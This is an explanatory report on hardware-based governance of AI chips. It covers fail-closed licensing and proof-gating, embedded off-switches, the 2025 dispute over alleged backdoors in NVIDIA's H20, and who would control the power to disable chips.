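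| Link limit | Keys of permitted partners, or a speed limit | The work inside a group, and groups that rarely exchange data | Which chips work together | Encryption or speed limits on the links | Chips with slower links have been on sale; partner lists are only proposals |
| Location check | Signed reply and its delay | The workload, the user and the exact building | The chip's identity and rough location | Signing key on the chip and landmark servers | In commercial use on some GPUs |
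| Proof-gating | Machine-checked proof about the kernels | Anything outside the specification, such as the user's aims | None, if the check stays on site | A proof checker that controls every launch, in a secure enclosure | No accelerator on sale has it |

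## Fail-closed chips and the dispute over kill switches

Proof-gated chips and licensed chips are both fail-closed, meaning they stop working if they don't receive a valid proof or a signed permission, respectively. A fail-open device keeps working when a check fails or cannot run. Owners of fail-closed chips lose working time to every false alarm, while fail-open chips expose the public to the risk that a forbidden job will run.

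### What a chip can do after a failed check

A check can fail because the operator sent no proof, because the checker rejected the proof, or because the checker never reached a verdict. That last failure might come from a dead clock battery, an expired specification or a proof too long for the checker's memory. A fail-closed chip has to treat the lack of a verdict as a rejection, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the job. Otherwise, an operator could run a forbidden kernel by attaching an overlong proof.

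| Response | How the owner recovers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the job | Submits a valid proof | Safe jobs wait while somebody repairs their proofs |
| Slow down | Submits a valid proof or licence | The slow chip can still run small forbidden jobs |
| Wait for a new licence | Obtains a signed permission | The authority can delay or say no |
| Disable itself for good | Buys another chip | A false alarm destroys the chip |

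Permanent disablement makes sense only as a response to a break-in, because proofs often fail for innocent reasons. In the flexHEG design, as Ansari describes it, sensors that detect a break-in can blow microscopic fuses in the chip. Those sensors would have to be very reliable. If one chip in 1,000 raised a false tamper alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each.

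RAND's version of the offline licence is gentler, slowing a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours. At 1% of that speed, it would need 116 days. But 100 slowed H100s could still retrain the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in about half a day. The slowdown is therefore useful against large training runs but would do little to prevent someone from altering a finished model.

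### A training cluster and a hospital scanner

For a training cluster, failing closed is the natural choice. A stopped run costs about $250,000 an hour for 100,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour, but it can resume from its saved weights. The operator may also have a strong motive to break the rules, and if the chips failed open, it would only have to disable the checker to do so.

GPUs in hospital scanners, by contrast, should fail open. Some CT and MRI scanners use NVIDIA GPUs to help turn raw measurements into images. If a GPU stops working while doctors are examining a stroke patient, the delay could cause lasting harm. The hospital also has no reason to run a forbidden job, and one H100 running for a year performs only about 1/317 of the European threshold.

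A GPU can't detect that it is inside a scanner. If every chip sold to scanner makers failed open, a developer could buy a few thousand of them and connect them. The exemption therefore has to depend on something the chip can check. The chip could check that it is isolated, since a chip that can't exchange data quickly with others is of little use for a large training run. It could also check which program it is running. A scanner runs the same kernels for years, so its maker could prove them safe once and the chip could store an approval that never expires. The chip would then fail closed for any new program but keep running the approved ones if the network, the licence or the checker failed.

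### One false refusal per chip per year

Suppose a month-long training run needs 100,000 chips, and each chip wrongly refuses to work once a year, at a random moment. That is very good reliability for a single chip, but across the cluster it means a refusal every 5.3 minutes on average, or about 8,200 during the month.

Most large training runs are synchronous, so one refusal stops all the chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how long such a stop lasts at Meta. At that scale, rebuilding the connections between chips and reloading the saved weights takes up to 10 minutes. Hardware fails about every 18 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%.

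False refusals would be more than three times as frequent as those hardware failures, and the average gap between them would be shorter than a restart. The run would advance only in the gaps that happened to last longer than 10 minutes. If a refusal during a restart forces the chips to begin the restart again, the share of time spent training is

e^(−10 ÷ 5.26) ≈ 15%

The 30-day job would take about 200 days, even if the hardware never failed.

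Meta's engineers reduced the time lost to hardware failures by dividing the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the stall for the other GPUs falls to 3 minutes. By the same formula, with 3-minute stalls the chips would train 57% of the time and finish in about 53 days. Quick recovery on the chip itself would save far more time. If the refusing chip repeated its check and resumed within five seconds while the others waited, all 8,200 refusals would take up 11 hours, or 1.6% of the month. To keep the loss to 1% with 10-minute restarts, each chip could wrongly refuse no more than once in 190 years.

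Some refusals would be correct even though the operator had done nothing wrong. In one of Meta's runs, a faulty server made 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, suddenly jump in value. If that happened on a chip serving the approved model, M, the hash of the weights would no longer match the one on record, and the chip would stop.

The calculation assumes that the refusals are independent. If a faulty rule update made all 100,000 chips refuse at the same moment, the training run would be interrupted only once. Simultaneous failures would be much worse for hospitals, because staff can usually send a patient to another scanner when one fails, but they couldn't if an update had stopped every scanner in the country.

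### A fallback that nobody can revoke

A chip that fails only partly needs rules for its reduced state. Petrie and colleagues call these a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights, because it guarantees owners some computing whatever the authority decides. When a chip's licence or current rules expired, it would still run two kinds of work:

- any program, if the chip belongs to a small cluster with slow links to the outside;
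- specific workloads that an authority has signed as permanently safe, such as an approved model with its safeguards or a common simulation.

Scanners and many of the chips that serve chatbots could run indefinitely under such rules. Owners of the chatbot chips would need a licence only to develop new models. Aarne and Petrie think states would also accept majority votes on new rules more easily if they could always fall back on the baseline, though the major powers would probably still refuse to be shut out of developing leading models.

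Petrie and Aarne describe a partly throttled baseline that nobody can revoke. It is hard to decide how severe the throttling should be, because the authority loses most of its control if the baseline allows too much, and the baseline hardly protects anyone if it allows too little.

The larger drawback is that nobody can force owners to install a correction. Suppose the baseline lets 64 chips work together if they send no more than one gigabyte a second to the outside, and somebody finds a way to make the chips undercount that traffic. The authority can publish a correction, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw will decline it and let the licence run out to enter the baseline. If the authority could impose the correction, it could also impose a baseline that allowed nothing, and the guarantee would be worthless. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for the first flexHEG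 devices.

### Off-switches built into the chip

James Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme relied on the chip's firmware, so a physical attack on a single point might defeat it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as sending a packet of data left or right. It operates in four steps:

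1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authority.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number. No other block can use the licence, and nobody can use it twice.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. The block subtracts one for every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops doing its part, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

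A fail-closed chip has a dead man's switch, which stops it from running unless somebody keeps renewing its permission. An authority couldn't rely on sending a "stop" signal instead, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker with the tools to edit circuits would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. If each edit had a 99% chance of success and the attacker needed 1,000 edits, the chance of all of them succeeding would be about 1 in 23,000. A design flaw shared by every block would invalidate this estimate, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

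The blocks don't protect the authority's own keys. An attacker who destroyed every copy of them would permanently disable all the chips, so Petrie suggests storing backups in different places. Flaws in the blocks could also stop legitimate work.

A block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie proposes licences that last for days so that chips can keep working through a network failure, but this doesn't help a chip that has just restarted. After a power cut, a hospital would need new licences before its scanner could work, perhaps delivered by satellite or on a storage device carried by hand. Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a version for AI data centres alone would still achieve it.

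Petrie suggests that later licences could permit only particular weights or workloads. The blocks could then back up a proof checker. If the checker had to sign a licence for each job it accepted, an attacker who skipped the check would be left with a chip that didn't work. Ansari judges that embedded off-switches still need research and development.

### The H20 summons

In 2025 the dispute over such switches centred on the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, but whose sale the US government blocked in April. According to CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May to require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. Members of the House of Representatives proposed the Chip Security Act, which had a similar aim, that month.

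In July the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to resume, and its AI Action Plan called on officials to explore location checks for advanced chips. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate back doors, hidden access that their makers could use to control them. It advised people in sensitive posts to consider Chinese products.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July to explain "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, according to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator said unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It gave no evidence that the H20 contained either technology, and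 the American proposals it mentioned were about locating chips. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to Tang's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025).

On 5 August, NVIDIA published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber addressed both Beijing and Washington, denying that NVIDIA's chips had kill switches and arguing that no law should require them.

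A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs warned that it might lead to a formal security review. Micron, an American memory-chip maker, failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese companies then had to remove its products. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China.

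It is hard to say how much fear of a kill switch contributed to this, because Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and American officials had irritated many people in China by publicly dismissing the H20 as outdated. Chinese developers still wanted NVIDIA's best processors. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) describes them looking for capacity in foreign data centres in November 2026. Renting makes them more dependent on others than owning an H20 would, because the data centre can close their accounts.

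### NVIDIA's three arguments

Reber's main technical argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security depends on several independent safeguards, and a switch that can stop every chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". This is a strong argument against a licensing authority whose keys control millions of chips. It is weaker against a proof checker that runs on the chip and accepts no outside commands, because an attacker couldn't stop the chip by sending it a message. But if every chip ran the same checker, a bug that made it reject everything after a certain date would stop them all, and one that made it accept false proofs would let workloads that break the rules run on any of them.

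NVIDIA's H100 already runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so a thief with the signing key could write firmware that disabled any H100 that loaded it. Customers accept this risk because the signature keeps out malicious firmware. A gate that admits only workloads proven to meet safety rules would have to offer a benefit large enough to justify a similar risk.

The historical argument concerns the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could listen in. Reber recalls that researchers found serious flaws and that the back door undermined users' trust. Unlike the Clipper keys, which gave access to people's conversations, the authority's keys for a proof gate wouldn't reveal anyone's data if stolen, because the proof checker needs none of the owner's secrets and can keep its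 results on site.

Clipper's best-known flaw is more worrying for proof-gating. Each chip had to send a block of data that investigators needed to find the key, and the receiving chip tested that block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that investigators couldn't decrypt. A modern 256-bit hash would rule out this kind of guessing, but a proof gate would also run on a device held by somebody who may want to defeat it and has plenty of time to look for mistakes.

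Reber's final argument is about consent. He accepts features such as "find my phone", which users can turn off, but compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A proof gate is more like a speed limiter, since it applies the same limit to every driver and nobody operates it from a distance. Owners still couldn't remove the gate, so Reber's objection holds unless they agreed to it. Petrie and colleagues suggest they could do so through a binding commitment to follow a set of rules for a fixed period, with no early withdrawal. But governments often impose safety rules without asking each user when the danger is to other people. NVIDIA itself has since made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some overseas companies, although the tool only reports on chips.

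### Who can change the rule

The strongest reply to Reber is that a remote switch gives somebody discretion over a particular chip, while a proof gate applies a published rule to every chip. An official who dislikes one company can withhold its licence but can't make a proof checker reject its valid proofs.

This holds only while the rule stays the same. The rule for M allows at most N operations. If the authority signs a new specification with N set to zero, no workload can comply, and every chip that installs the update stops. The authority could also require a property that nobody knows how to prove, let the current specification expire without signing another, or target one owner with a rule that covers only certain chip numbers. Publishing the rule would make such moves visible but would not stop the chips from enforcing it.

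The original flexHEG vision was to prevent this by restricting what future rules could contain. Petrie and colleagues now think that is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Somebody would have to define terms such as "kill switch" precisely enough for a device to recognise one, and write permanent firmware that enforced the definition without mistakes. Aarne and Petrie describe a simpler safeguard, a ratchet that lets rules become looser but never stricter. Making updates voluntary has nearly the same effect, since owners would install only the ones that benefited them. Both approaches protect owners from harmful new rules, but they also prevent the authority from responding to a newly discovered danger or closing a loophole.

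### Open designs and several keyholders

Proponents of flexHEG respond to fears of hidden back doors by proposing open designs that outsiders could inspect. This would improve on the situation in the H20 dispute, where NVIDIA could offer little more than assurances because outsiders can't fully inspect its chips. It would also avoid one of the Clipper chip's weaknesses, since the government kept that chip's cipher secret.

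But openness doesn't guarantee that reviewers will notice a flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers, and they think similar weaknesses in a physical enclosure might be harder to spot. The accelerator beside the guarantee processor would probably remain proprietary. And if the published design includes a licence requirement, everyone can see that the authority can stop the chip, but publication doesn't limit how the authority uses that power.

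The proposed safeguard against abuse of that power is to divide it among several keyholders, so that no single state could stop a chip by withholding a licence. The choice of keyholders matters, because two US government agencies each held half of every Clipper key, and this division did little to reassure anyone who distrusted that government.

Rival states would be more independent keyholders, but they could use their signatures as leverage. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign new rules and let the old ones expire, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working. Allowing a majority to extend the old rules would prevent this, unless the state could persuade enough others to join it. With three keyholders, two could extort the third. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail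 how to share the power to disable chips, and considers the idea politically speculative because many states would see it as a threat to their sovereignty.

Neither reply deals much with the chips' owners. In these proposals the keyholders are mainly governments, and perhaps a few very large companies, so a hospital would have no vote on the rules that could stop its scanner. The proposals also don't specify who would pay for a month of lost training after a faulty update, or how quickly an owner could get a wrongly refused chip working again.
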